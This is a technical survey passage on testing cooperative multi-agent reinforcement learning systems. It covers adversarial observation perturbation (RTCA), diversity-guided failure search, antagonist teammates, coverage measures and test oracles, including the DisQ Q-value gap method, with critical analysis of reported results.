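*Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) presents RTCA, a method designed to find which agents' mistakes hurt a team most. The test slightly falsifies what some agents, the victims, observe, without changing the environment or the policies. At each step, the tester sets the number of victims, and RTCA chooses which agents they are and what mistakes they should make.

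Zhou and Liu's method needs to predict how much a mistake will reduce the team's reward. Many training methods for teams already produce an estimate of future reward, but they base it on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action, so it may be wrong about bad actions. Zhou and Liu therefore train a new estimate, Q̃(s, a), of the total reward the team will collect if it takes joint action a in state s and then continues as usual. They gather the data by running the trained team and occasionally making it take random actions.

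RTCA then searches for the victims and actions with the lowest Q̃. It begins with 400 random candidates, each a list of victims with an action for each. It forms new candidates by a method called differential evolution, which adds half the difference between two candidates to a third:

D_new = D₁ + 0.5 (D₂ − D₃)

RTCA mixes each new candidate with an existing one and keeps whichever is predicted to give the team a worse result. It then uses the gradient of each victim's network to find a small change in the observation, at most 0.1 per value, that pushes the victim towards the chosen action. RTCA repeats this procedure at every step, so the choice of victims can change during the episode.

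Zhou and Liu tested the method on small StarCraft battles, with 32 episodes per condition. The table shows how often teams trained with QMIX, a standard method for cooperative agents, won their battles. The column "Misled at random" covers a simpler attack that uses the same gradient technique to make randomly chosen victims take any action other than the one they would have taken.

| Units on the map | Undisturbed | Random noise: 1 / 2 victims | Misled at random: 1 / 2 victims | RTCA: 1 / 2 victims |
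|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 97% | 100% / 90% | 90% / 42% | 84% / 29% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97% | 100% / 94% | 65% / 13% | 52% / 10% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90% | 94% / 94% | 65% / 13% | 32% / 0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90% | 90% / 90% | 61% / 6% | 35% / 6% |

Random noise did almost no harm, so a tester who tried only that would have called these teams robust. Choosing the victims carefully helped most where the units have different roles. Among eight identical Marines, several may be equally good victims, and the difference between 90% and 84% could easily be due to chance. With 32 episodes, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

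The special reward estimate also made RTCA more effective. Against a team trained with a different method, VDN, on the map with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, RTCA cut the team's win rate to 6% with one victim. When RTCA used VDN's own estimate from training instead, the team won 42% of its battles.

Zhou and Liu also compared RTCA with two trained attackers, but this comparison is less fair because they trained both attackers to disturb every agent at once. In the tests, the attackers could disturb only one or two agents, which changed at random from step to step.

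The RTCA paper counts it as an advantage that the victims keep changing, since this makes an attack harder to notice. For a tester worried about ordinary faults, it is a drawback, because a fault such as a dirty camera stays on the same robot. The dirt is also unlikely to blur the picture in the most damaging way. RTCA shows how badly small errors can harm a team, but it does not estimate how often that will happen. It also needs access to the victims' networks, which a tester of another company's agents may not have.

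### Looking for different failures of a team

A search for the worst case can return the same failure many times. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MASTest, which also aims for variety. MASTest divides the states into a coarse grid to compare runs, then looks for runs unlike earlier ones. It measures individual diversity, in the behaviour of each agent, and team diversity, in the behaviour of the group.

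A team test needs both measures. Suppose several robots have to spread out over a set of landmarks. If two of them swap landmarks, each follows a new path, but the team does the same thing as before. Two robots can also follow familiar paths but reach the same crossing at the same moment for the first time. Measuring each robot separately would reveal nothing new in that run, even if it ended in a collision.

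After finding varied behaviour, MASTest identifies critical states and tries to cause failures by changing the agents' actions there, adapting the changes as it goes. Pang and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that timing matters because most isolated errors leave a policy time to recover and do no harm. But at the doorway, a single wrong action causes a collision.

Ma and colleagues tested MASTest on Coop Navi, a cooperative navigation task, and on StarCraft II. The failures it found were, on average, 30% to 104% farther apart than those found by other methods in Coop Navi, and 74% to 370% farther apart in StarCraft II. It also found 71% to 300% more failure patterns in Coop Navi and 50% to 500% more in StarCraft II. These results support the claim that MASTest finds more varied failures, but percentages can make small differences look large, since a 500% increase could mean six patterns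 instead of one.

The policy did not choose the changed action, so each of these failures shows only that the team could not recover from that error. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the error could occur in use, for instance through a faulty motor or an unfamiliar teammate.

### Teammates that fail

In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) replace whole agents. Each working member of the team, or protagonist, has an antagonist that represents the same agent after a failure. The antagonists receive the team's reward with the sign reversed, so they learn to make the team do as badly as possible.

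The tester sets the antagonist ratio, the share of the team that has failed. With eight agents and a ratio of 0.25, each episode starts by replacing two randomly chosen agents with their antagonists. The mixed team then plays the episode, and the tester records the average return, the number of safety violations or another relevant measure. Both groups learn from these episodes during training, but not during testing.

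Choosing the failed agents at random keeps training manageable. Preparing for every possible set of four failed teammates would take 35 antagonist teams for each member of an eight-agent team. Phan and colleagues train only 16 policies, a protagonist and an antagonist for each position. Only the antagonists can tell which agents have failed, so the protagonists have to learn not to trust their teammates blindly.

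Earlier adversaries specialised in one system and needed retraining for the next. Phan and colleagues intend their antagonists as a test suite for other teams, and they report that the method was effective for both training and testing in a simulated factory. However, a reused antagonist may have learned to exploit the habits of the team it trained with, such as using a shared machine in a fixed order. A team without those habits could pass the test and still be vulnerable to an adversary trained against it.

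Antagonists also represent a severe kind of failure, since they deliberately get in the way, whereas a broken robot usually stops or wanders. Passing a test against them is strong evidence that a team can cope with faulty members, but a team that fails may still cope with ordinary breakdowns. The proportion of failed members matters too, since a team that copes with one may collapse with three. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues criticise earlier work for fixing the number of agents that change.

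The timing of a disturbance determines what the test measures. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes robustness (stability under uncertainty) from resilience (the ability to recover from a disruption). RTCA interferes at every step and leaves the team no time to recover, so it tests only robustness. To test resilience, the tester would have to stop the disturbance partway through the episode and see whether performance returns to normal.

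### Multi-agent learning as the tester

Multi-agent learning can also be used to test a single agent. In *MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025), the policy under test drives one car, and multi-agent learning is applied to the traffic around it. Liang and Zheng argue that many accidents arise from the combined movements of several vehicles, which a tester controlling only one of the surrounding cars would miss. They also criticise methods that fix every trajectory in advance, because the other cars then cannot respond to the tested car.

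Liang and Zheng train the surrounding cars to approach the tested car and enclose it. This training takes about 15 minutes in a simplified simulator. In the full simulator, a set of rules turns the cars' movements into ordinary manoeuvres such as braking and changing lanes. Once a surrounding car gets into position, a rule-based fuzzer takes over and makes it carry out one of four patterns drawn from real pre-crash situations, such as cutting in front of the tested car and braking. They report a rate of safety violations up to 136.2% higher than that of the best earlier method.

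The learned traffic is part of the test case, and the driving system is still a single policy under test. The tester does not judge whether the traffic cooperates well, and would need different tests to judge a team of cars.

The traffic must stay on the road and must not run into other vehicles. Even with these constraints, the tested car may be unable to avoid a crash. If a car cuts in close ahead and brakes hard, the driver behind may hit it no matter how they react.

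### Could any policy have passed?

Pang and colleagues count a crash as a bug only if an optimal policy could have avoided it. Since nobody has an optimal policy for city driving, testers use good policies instead. Kang and colleagues used one such policy for each task, and Betten and colleagues used the set of policies described in the first section.

Betten and colleagues also use their set to build test suites that work for more than one policy. A case that makes one policy fail may not be hard for others. When they ran other good policies on cases where MDPFuzz had made one Breakout policy fail, those policies failed only 23.5% of the time. To find cases that are hard in general, they run m policies on each candidate case and score its difficulty as the share of policies that fail, or zero if all of them fail. With 15 policies, the highest possible score is therefore 14/15.

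They then ran 20 other policies on the selected cases. When the cases came from failures that MDPFuzz had generated, suites selected using 15 policies had failure rates 5 to 17 percentage points higher, depending on the game, than suites selected using one. Using more policies for selection produced harder suites, but each extra policy helped less than the one before while adding the same amount of computation.

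Choosing the hardest cases can still produce a narrow suite. In the game Asterix, a single policy accounted for 91% of passes on the 2,500 hardest cases. Betten and colleagues avoid this by sorting cases into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are, then keeping the hardest case in each cell. In Space Invaders, this raised the number of distinct observations per case from about 2 to about 31. In Breakout, the simplest of the four games, the number fell slightly.

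With several agents, whether a test case is solvable depends on which agents the tester may replace. Suppose two robots have to carry a crate too heavy for one, and robot 2 has broken down. No policy for robot 1 will get the crate moved. But if the tester checks the case by replacing both robots with a well-trained pair, the pair succeeds and the case appears solvable, even though replacing robot 1 alone would not solve it.

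The definition therefore has to hold the co-players fixed. A case x is solvable for agent i with co-players π_-i if there is some policy π_i for which

TC(exec(x, π_i, π_-i)) = 0

where TC is the failure criterion and 0 means a pass. If the whole team is under test, the question is whether some joint policy π gives TC(exec(x, π)) = 0. Tests with failed teammates need the same care. If half a team consists of antagonists, perhaps nobody could do the job with the other half, and a low score would then not count against the protagonists.

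Checking this is harder than for one agent. A tester could replace robot 1's policy with each of 15 good policies and keep robot 2 unchanged, but all 15 may fail because they learned different conventions from robot 2's. Training a best response to the specific co-players is a stronger check, though the tester may have to repeat the training for every set of co-players.

A best response is trained for one known partner, an advantage that the policy under test may lack. At the doorway, a best response earns +4 whether its partner always goes or always waits. A robot that is equally likely to meet either partner and cannot tell them apart can earn at most 2 on average, by always waiting. If a tester expected +4 every time, even the best possible policy for this robot would appear to fail. A fair standard for unfamiliar partners is the best that one policy can do across the whole set of partners,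 using only what it can observe.

A reusable test suite must include the co-players as well as the starting states and seeds. If a supplier updates a co-player, the tester has to recheck which cases are solvable and how difficult they are. A case that was hard because a teammate blocked a corridor may become trivial once the teammate learns to step aside.

### How much testing is enough

Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, the share of the program's code that their tests have run. A policy has no comparable code, so testers usually measure the share of states they have visited, often after dividing the states into a grid. Using state coverage to guide the search for failures has a poor record with single agents. The results on MDPFuzz without its probability model are one example, and Kang and colleagues suggest that SeqDivFuzz found few crashes because it aimed for coverage.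 State coverage can still show what a set of tests left out, even if increasing it does not produce more failures.

When testing a team, the tester has to decide whether to count each agent's states separately or count the states of the whole group. Four robots on a floor of 25 squares can stand in 303,600 different arrangements if no two share a square. If they travel in convoy, each robot can visit all 25 squares in a few dozen steps without meeting another head-on. Counting each robot's squares separately would show full coverage, even though the tests had included very few of the arrangements in which collisions are likely.

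Testers can also measure how varied the failures are, but the result depends on what they compare. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from about eight groups of starting conditions but showed only two kinds of behaviour, while QDFuzz's came from two groups and showed about 16 kinds. The same can happen with co-players, so it makes more sense to count distinct behaviours than networks. Twelve partners from twelve training runs look like a varied sample, but they amount to one partner if all of them go first at the doorway.

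Coverage of interactions comes closer to what a multi-agent test needs. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure for teams of language-model agents. The tool reads a program's source code and lists the orders in which its agents may legitimately act. Inter-agent coverage is the share of these orders that occurred in the tests, and intra-agent coverage is the share of each agent's expected and faulty behaviours that occurred.

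One example in the Flare paper is a video-making program with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. If the program fixes the order of work, there is only one legitimate path, so a single successful run gives full inter-agent coverage. If the voice actor and the graphic designer can work in either order, there are two such paths. Flare looks for uncovered behaviour by changing the order in which agents start, where the program allows it, or by changing one agent's settings or underlying language model. Changing the model amounts to testing the other agents with a new co-player.

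On 16 programs, Flare reached 96.9% inter-agent and 91.1% intra-agent coverage and found 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems. The best competing tools reached 87.4% and 90.1% but found only a few crashes. The gap in coverage is too small to explain the difference in failures found. High coverage is of little value if the test oracle cannot detect the failures that occur, and the other tools mostly detect crashes. Flare also checks whether the agents did their jobs, for example by looking for a director that never stops.

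Flare's measure does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because learned policies have no list of legitimate orders. Testers would have to define the interactions that matter in each task, such as who yields to whom or who reaches a shared machine first. The doorway example has four possible interactions: both robots go, both wait, or either one goes while the other waits. Self-play with team A from the previous section produces only one of these, and adding self-play with team B and both mixed pairs produces the other three.

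The doorway also shows that a test can cover every state without covering every co-player. It has only one state, so a single run with one partner achieves full state coverage. In a longer task, a tester could visit every state with a partner that always gives way, and learn nothing about what happens in those states with a partner that always tries to go first. Covering both requires testing each state with each partner, so 200 starting states, 12 partners and two roles require 4,800 runs. Using only one partner would cut this to 400 runs, which would still cover all 200 starting states.

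## Judging one agent and judging a team with a shared goal

A test run records states, actions and rewards, and the tester then has to decide whether the policy passed. In ordinary software testing this is often easy because a specification gives the right output for each input, so a sorting program that returns 3, 1, 2 is clearly wrong. But there is no table of the right action for every state the agent can reach. If there were, the table could be used to control the agent, and training would be unnecessary. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling right results from wrong ones the oracle problem.

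The number of states is not the only difficulty, because several behaviours may be acceptable and good in different ways. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, by Zhang, Song and colleagues, compares two controllers that balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Controller A steadies the rod in 10 seconds on average, but overshoots by 15 degrees in the worst case. Controller B takes 15 seconds and never overshoots by more than 5 degrees. Neither controller is incorrect, and which one is better depends on the use.

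Testers therefore rely on partial oracles, which check only one aspect of a run. Four kinds are common in single-agent testing: forbidden events, return thresholds, comparisons between easier and harder situations, and comparisons with a better policy. Testers can use all four on a team with a shared reward, because each run still has one return. They also don't have to check whether the agents divided the gains fairly. But testers can misjudge a team in ways that don't arise with a single agent.

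### Forbidden events

The simplest oracle is a list of events that must not happen. STARLA, the genetic search described in the previous section, uses one. Its "faulty states" break a requirement set in advance and often end the episode. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car hitting an obstacle.

This oracle takes little compute to run and its verdicts are easy to explain, but it can't detect failures that aren't on its list. It passes a spacecraft that hovers until time runs out and a car that misses a pedestrian by a centimetre, because neither one crashes.

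With a team, some forbidden events don't appear in any one agent's record. Suppose two warehouse robots must not enter the same square at the same time. Each robot's log shows an ordinary move, so the tester can find a collision only by comparing the two logs. With ten robots, there are 45 pairs to check.

A team can also avoid every event on the list because its agents are stuck waiting for each other. If both robots at the doorway always wait, they never collide, and a tester who forbids only collisions will pass a team that never gets through the door. The list should therefore include deadlock, but then the tester has to decide how long robots may wait for each other before the wait counts as deadlock.

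In their study of coordination failures, Gross and colleagues could not use the conditions that end an episode as forbidden events in any of their four environments. Two of the environments have no failure condition and always run for a fixed number of steps. In the other two, the end condition occurred in every recorded episode. One of these is Knight Wizard Zombies, in which two agents hold off zombies until one of the agents dies or a zombie crosses the grid. When every episode ends in defeat, the end condition can't distinguish a good defence from a poor one.

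### Returns below a threshold

A return is available in every environment, so it can serve as an oracle where no suitable event exists. Gross and colleagues count a run as a failure if its total reward R is below a threshold θ. They set the threshold in two ways, both based on how the same team performs from randomly chosen starting states. One is

θ = μ − kσ

where μ is the team's mean return, σ is the standard deviation and k sets how bad a run must be. If the mean is −35, the standard deviation is 10 and k is 2, a run fails when it earns less than −55. The other way is to use a low quantile, such as the return that only the worst 5% of runs fail to exceed.

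Both thresholds are relative to a policy's own usual performance, so neither can show that this performance is bad. Suppose a policy earns 100 when it lands safely and 0 when it crashes, and it crashes in 30% of episodes. Its mean is 70 and its standard deviation is about 46, so with k = 2 the threshold is about −22 and no crash counts as a failure. No policy can have more than 20% of its returns below μ − 2σ, however badly it behaves.

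This happened in the study in a game called Coin Collector, where a team trained with a shared network earned 21 points on average and a team with separate networks earned 94. By the μ − 2σ rule, both failed in at most 0.04% of episodes, which made them the most robust teams in the study. The low failure rate means that each team rarely scored far below its own average, which doesn't show that the first team played well.

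The quantile has a related limitation. With a threshold at the 5th percentile, about 5% of random runs fail by construction, even if the policy is perfect. The threshold therefore can't show whether a policy is good enough, but it is useful for comparing test methods because every method starts from the same base rate. Gross and colleagues use μ − 2σ to describe their teams and the 5th percentile to compare ways of finding failures.

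When a team shares one return, a member that contributes nothing can go unnoticed. If one of three robots never works, the return is lower in every run, so no run stands out from the team's average. Comparing the team's return with that of a stronger team would reveal the loss. In practice, an agent can get credit during training for what its teammates did and learn to do little itself, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

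### Easier and harder versions of a situation

Metamorphic testing avoids the need to know the right result by comparing two runs whose results should be related. Eniser, Gros and colleagues applied this to policies in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022). Their relation is that a policy that solves a harder situation should also solve an easier one. Suppose x′ is the same test case as x, but with an obstacle removed. The policy has a defect if

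TC(exec(x, π)) = 0 and TC(exec(x′, π)) = 1

meaning that it passes the harder case and fails the easier one. The actions that worked with the obstacle in place would also have worked without it, so the failure on x′ was avoidable. The tester can establish this without training any other policy, unlike in the checks for solvability in the previous section.

The oracle doesn't flag a policy that fails both cases, so it can miss the worst policies. It also depends on the tester being right about which case is easier. Removing an obstacle reliably makes a case easier if the obstacle was only in the way. If the policy used it as a landmark, removing it may make the case harder for that policy, but a failure is still a defect because the original actions would still have worked.

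The same argument holds for a whole team. If the team passes a test with a crate on the floor but fails without it, the joint policy has a defect, because the agents could have repeated the joint actions that worked when the crate was there.

The argument can fail when only one member is under test. Suppose a crate blocks robot 2's usual path to the doorway, so it takes another route and robot 1 gets through alone. Without the crate, robot 2 reaches the doorway at the same time as robot 1 and they collide. Removing the obstacle has made robot 1's task harder because its co-player behaves differently. To use the relation for one agent, the tester has to check that the change makes that agent's task easier even after its co-players react.

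Testers can also check a team by swapping its members, which they can't do with a single agent. If two robots are physically identical, exchanging their starting positions should not change how well the team does. When the robots have separate networks, a drop in the score may mean that one of them learned to work on only one side of the room. Whether this is a defect depends on how the team will be used, since it does no harm if each robot always starts on its own side.

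### Comparison with a better policy

A low return may be the best that anyone could have earned from a difficult start. In *Debugging a Policy* (2022), Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues test whether a different policy would have done better. If J(s, π) is the return that policy π earns on average from state s, then π has a defect at s when some other policy π′ satisfies

J(s, π′) > J(s, π)

Ideally π′ would be the best possible policy, but finding it usually takes too much computation. Steinmetz and colleagues approximate the comparison with heuristics from automated planning, a branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Even if π′ does no better than the tested policy, that policy may still be poor, because π′ may have the same weakness. The comparison also covers only what the reward measures.

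A variant that needs less computation compares actions instead of returns. DeepXplore, a tool for testing image-based networks, gives several networks the same input and reports cases where their outputs differ. With policies, this method can flag correct behavior as a fault, because two different actions can be equally good. For example, a spacecraft may be able to fly around a hill on either side.

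With a single agent, equally good actions are only a minor problem for the tester. In a Markov decision process, a policy that chooses any of the optimal actions in each state is optimal, so the tester can mark every optimal action as correct.

With a team, a tester can't accept an agent's action just because it belongs to some optimal joint policy, since the same action can be disastrous as part of another. At the doorway, team A (robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits) and team B (the reverse) both earn the maximum of +4. Each robot goes in one of these policies and waits in the other, so a tester who accepted either action from either robot would accept both robots going, which causes a collision. If each robot independently follows team A half the time and team B half the time, the pair averages −0.5, even though both policies are optimal.

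Comparing the robots' actions with a single reference team also gives the wrong verdict:

| Robot 1 / Robot 2 | Score | Compared with team A | Compared with team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes / waits | +4 | both match | both differ |
| Waits / goes | +4 | both differ | both match |
| Goes / goes | −10 | robot 2 differs | robot 1 differs |
| Waits / waits | 0 | robot 1 differs | robot 2 differs |

A tester who used team A as the reference would find more wrong actions in team B, which plays perfectly, than in a pair that collides. The choice of reference also determines which robot appears to be at fault after a collision, so finding the responsible agent needs a separate method. The number of references grows quickly too. Four robots that have to pass through a door one at a time can do so in 24 equally good orders.

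Comparing the team's total return with the best possible return avoids the ambiguity, because both reference teams earn +4. The tester learns that a colliding pair fell 14 points short, but not which convention it should have followed.

Checking that each agent plays its best response to the others can also miss a better joint policy. In the lever game from the section on testing goals, if a fixed team always pulls the 0.9 lever, neither player can gain by switching alone, so both pass this check. The team would earn 0.1 more if both switched to the same 1-point lever, but testers can find this loss only by comparing joint policies.

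### Human judges and oracles for training programs

When testers can't write down a criterion, they often ask people to watch the agent and judge. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from research on programs that train agents, where judges look at the agents a program produces and decide whether the program contains a bug.

The fuzzy-logic oracle from the first section is an automated alternative that checks whether an agent's behaviour follows randomly generated rewards. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that it did better than human judges in the more complex of two environments. Zhang's 2026 thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software*, reported less favourable results. Five judges watched animations of each agent before and after training, looked at its reward and loss curves, and voted. In Frozen Lake, where the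 agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, the oracle found 4 of 36 bugs and the judges found 23. In MountainCar, the oracle found 9 of 20 and the judges found 8. The thesis concludes that the oracle is not significantly better than people overall.

A later oracle from the same group uses tasks with a known solution. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 random linear systems, in which the next state is X(t+1) = AX(t) + BU(t), where X is the state and U is the agent's action. They keep only systems for which they know a controller that brings the state to rest. Such a system has a Lyapunov function V(X) = XᵀPX, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step under the known controller. They use the program under test to train an agent, rewarding it for a low V, and then try its actions in 800 random states. An agent passes if V falls in a large enough share of those states, and the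 program passes if enough of its agents pass.

They tested this on 56 programs with bugs and 56 without:

| Judge | Share of states where V must fall | Share of agents that must pass | Bugs found (of 56) | False alarms (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov oracle | 100% | 75% | 45 | 15 |
| Lyapunov oracle | 97.5% | 75% | 36 | 2 |
| Lyapunov oracle | 95% | 75% | 34 | 0 |
| Three people | – | – | 38 | 38 |

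The judges called 68% of the buggy programs buggy, and also 68% of the sound ones, so overall their verdicts did not distinguish the two. False alarms were likely because the judges labelled six recorded runs per program, and one run labelled abnormal was enough to fail the program. They also spent only about half a minute on each run. The five judges in the other experiment had more to look at and did much better on Frozen Lake, so these results are a poor basis for a general claim about human judgement.

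The 56 sound programs are copies of only three programs, with harmless instructions added, so the oracle's false-alarm rate on other programs is largely unknown. In the strictest setting, the oracle failed all 15 sound copies of one program, TD3, and none of the others, which amounts to misjudging one program 15 times. It also failed all 15 buggy versions of TD3, so its verdict didn't distinguish sound versions of that program from buggy ones.

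None of these experiments involved a multi-agent training program. To extend the Lyapunov idea to one, a tester would need a game with a known solution, which might not be unique. In the doorway example, an oracle would have to accept both team A and team B. If the program trains one shared policy for robots that can't tell themselves apart, the oracle would have to reject both teams and accept only the cautious rule of going with probability 2/9.

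### A test for miscoordination

None of the four oracles distinguishes a team whose members choose badly from a team whose members make good but incompatible choices. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as a failure that comes from incompatible choices rather than from one agent's inability to act well on its own. Each agent takes the action it estimates to be best, but together the actions defeat the shared goal. A collision between A's robot 1 and B's robot 2 at the doorway fits this definition, but a robot steering into the door frame by itself does not.

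They keep this definition separate from the threshold on returns. Their method is designed to find coordination failures, while their experiments measure low returns.

The method uses estimates that the agents already contain. Each agent has a network that estimates, for every available action, how much reward the team will collect if the agent takes that action and then continues with its best actions. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Since all the agents receive the same reward, their highest Q-values should be roughly equal in any given situation. Gross and colleagues measure the disagreement by adding up the differences between all pairs of agents:

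D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ|, summed over all pairs i < j

Here Qᵢᵐᵃˣ is agent i's highest Q-value, based on what it observes in state s. If three agents have highest values of −40, −42 and −55, the pairwise differences are 2, 15 and 13, so D(s) is their sum, 30.

A state has a Q-value gap if D(s) is above a threshold λ. Gross and colleagues set λ to the 90th percentile of D measured at the start of 25 episodes, so about 10% of starting states should exceed it. The threshold is imprecise with only 25 episodes. In a check of the calibration, the share of states above λ averaged 12.8% and ranged from about 4% to 25%.

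The test method, DisQ, calculates D for each candidate starting state and runs only the candidates with a gap. Each skipped candidate requires one calculation per agent instead of a whole simulated episode. DisQ can filter candidates from any generator. Gross and colleagues combined it with random testing and with a genetic search for starting states with low returns. In the genetic search, states without a gap get the worst possible score, so the search never builds on them.

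The method works only if each agent has its own Q-values and the tester can access them. Many cooperative training methods estimate future reward with one network for the whole team, so there are no separate estimates to compare.

### Where the gap helped and where it did not

The experiments covered eight tasks, each with a team trained on a shared network (centralised) and a team with separate networks (decentralised). Five of the tasks were versions of Simple Spread, in which two to six agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the goal but can't move, and has to direct another agent there. Each method was run 25 times with a budget of 1,000 episodes per run, and skipped candidates counted towards the budget.

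The decentralised Speaker Listener team gave the clearest success:

| Method | Episodes run | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random testing with gap selection | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with gap selection | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

Genetic search with gap selection found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, almost as many as random testing found in 25,000. Part of this improvement came from the genetic search. Gap selection roughly doubled the failure rate of both random testing and genetic search. A tester with a fast simulator might still prefer genetic search without gap selection, which found the most failures in total.

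In other tasks, gap selection made testing worse. Gross and colleagues report an odds ratio for each method, which divides its odds of failure (failed runs divided by passed runs) by those of random testing. For the centralised team of three in Simple Spread, selecting random states by their gap gave an odds ratio of 0.67, meaning that runs failed less often than in random testing. Gap selection reduced the genetic search's failure rate even more, from 20.7% to 5.9%.

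In Knight Wizard Zombies, no method changed the average return by more than 0.3% or found failures at a significantly different rate. The agents' starting positions account for only 0.4% of the variation in returns there, compared with 7% in Simple Spread with two agents. The wizard's early moves hardly matter, so choosing among starting positions can have little effect on the results.

Gross and colleagues conclude that gap selection improves both generators in most cases. Their figures support this for random testing, where the failure rate rose in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and training regime, but for genetic search it rose in only 8.

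Gap selection also depends on well-trained estimates. With decentralised teams in two-agent Simple Spread, the genetic search found lower returns without gap selection when the agents had trained for 4,000 steps or fewer, but found lower returns with gap selection from 8,000 steps on. With partly trained centralised teams, the odds ratio for random testing with gap selection fell as low as 0.53. For a fully trained team, however, the size of the gap was informative, since raising λ so that only larger gaps counted led to steadily lower returns.

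### Does a low return mean poor coordination?

Gross and colleagues checked how closely low returns match coordination failures by looking for visible signs of miscoordination in 25,000 random episodes per team. The sign was a collision in two-agent Simple Spread and, in Speaker Listener, the listener finishing closest to a wrong landmark.

| Task and training | Sign of miscoordination | In failures | In other episodes |
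|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, centralised | collision | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Simple Spread, decentralised | collision | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Speaker Listener, centralised | wrong landmark | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Speaker Listener, decentralised | wrong landmark | 99.2% | 64.4% |

Low returns and miscoordination are associated in all four rows. In decentralised Simple Spread, a failing episode is more than twice as likely to include a collision as a passing one. But more than half of the failures include no collision, and the oracle passes about 90% of the episodes in which the agents collide. Out of 1,000 random episodes, about 50 fail, and about 24 of these include a collision. Of the 950 that pass, about 206 include one.

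This may be because the return did not include collisions. Simple Spread combines a shared reward for covering landmarks with an individual penalty for collisions, and the tester can choose their weights. Gross and colleagues state that their rewards penalise collisions, but the average returns in their main experiment match those they report for the setting in which the individual penalty has zero weight. If they used that setting, the penalty can't have produced the association with collisions. The association could instead arise because two agents that head for the same landmark may collide and also leave the other landmark uncovered, which lowers the return.

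The study's clearest success came in Speaker Listener, where the teams may have had little coordination to lose. The listener finished closest to a wrong landmark in about 66% of all episodes. The standard version of the task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would do so about 67% of the time. By this measure, the teams had hardly learned to communicate. A threshold based on their own returns still passes 95% of their episodes, because going to the wrong landmark is normal for them.

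### Why agreement does not prove coordination

A gap is a reason to run a test, but a tester can't treat the absence of a gap as a pass. In a separate experiment, Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random episodes for each of four teams. For each episode that failed, they recorded when, if ever, D exceeded λ.

| Task and training | Failures | Gap at the start | Gap only later | No gap at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
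| Simple Spread (2 agents), centralised | 233 | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Simple Spread (2 agents), decentralised | 291 | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 261 | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 266 | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |

About 10% of all episodes start with a gap by construction, so the 10.7% and 6.0% for Knight Wizard Zombies are no better than chance. In three of the four rows, most failures never show a gap.

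Watching D throughout the episode would help with some teams. In decentralised Simple Spread, D exceeded λ at some point in 81.8% of failures and 37.6% of other episodes. For the centralised team, the figures were 26.2% and 25.2%, so a gap during the episode was no evidence of failure. Centralised agents share one network, so their estimates can differ only when their observations differ. If the network's estimate for a situation is too high, it can easily be too high for every agent at once.

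The doorway example shows how agents can agree on the expected return and still fail. A's robot 1 has learned to go first and estimates a return of +4, which is correct with its own partner. B's robot 2 has also learned to go first and also estimates +4. When the two meet, D is zero, but they collide and lose 10 points. D compares only their estimates of how well the episode will end, so it doesn't measure their disagreement about who should go first. The same can happen within a single team if an unfamiliar state leads two teammates to both act as if they had priority.

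One of the two cases that Gross and colleagues examine in detail shows a shared error of this kind. Two centralised agents in Simple Spread both estimated a return of about −40. Their estimates differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79. The actual return was −83, so each estimate was wrong by about 43, almost ten times the difference between them.

Agents can also disagree without being miscoordinated, because they often observe different things and one may have good reason to estimate a lower return. In the standard Speaker Listener task, the speaker observes which landmark is the goal but not where anything is, so its estimate can't change with the listener's starting position. A large gap between the two agents' estimates may then mean only that the listener starts far from the landmarks, which would lower the return however well they communicate.

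The other detailed case has the same ambiguity. Two decentralised agents in Simple Spread had a gap of 9.57 between their estimates, above their threshold of 6.79, and the episode earned −107. But both had estimated about −95, when the team's average was about −35, so a tester could have picked out this state from the low estimates alone. The study does not compare gap selection with choosing the states where all agents estimate a low return, so it can't show how much of gap selection's success comes from disagreement.

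Comparing estimates also assumes that all the agents are estimating the same reward. Agents with different rewards can have very different estimates and both be right, because the same outcome may be good for one and bad for the other. When Gross and colleagues shifted the weight in two-agent Simple Spread from the shared reward to the individual one, the advantage of genetic search with gap selection over random testing shrank from about 11 points to about 1 for decentralised teams. However, the returns also shrank towards zero.

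## When agents have different interests

When one player wins at chess, the other loses, so the same run is a success for one policy and a failure for the other. An outcome like this is an agent-relative failure. To record it, the tester gives each agent i its own failure criterion, TC_i, and must specify which agent's criterion determines whether a run counts as a failure.

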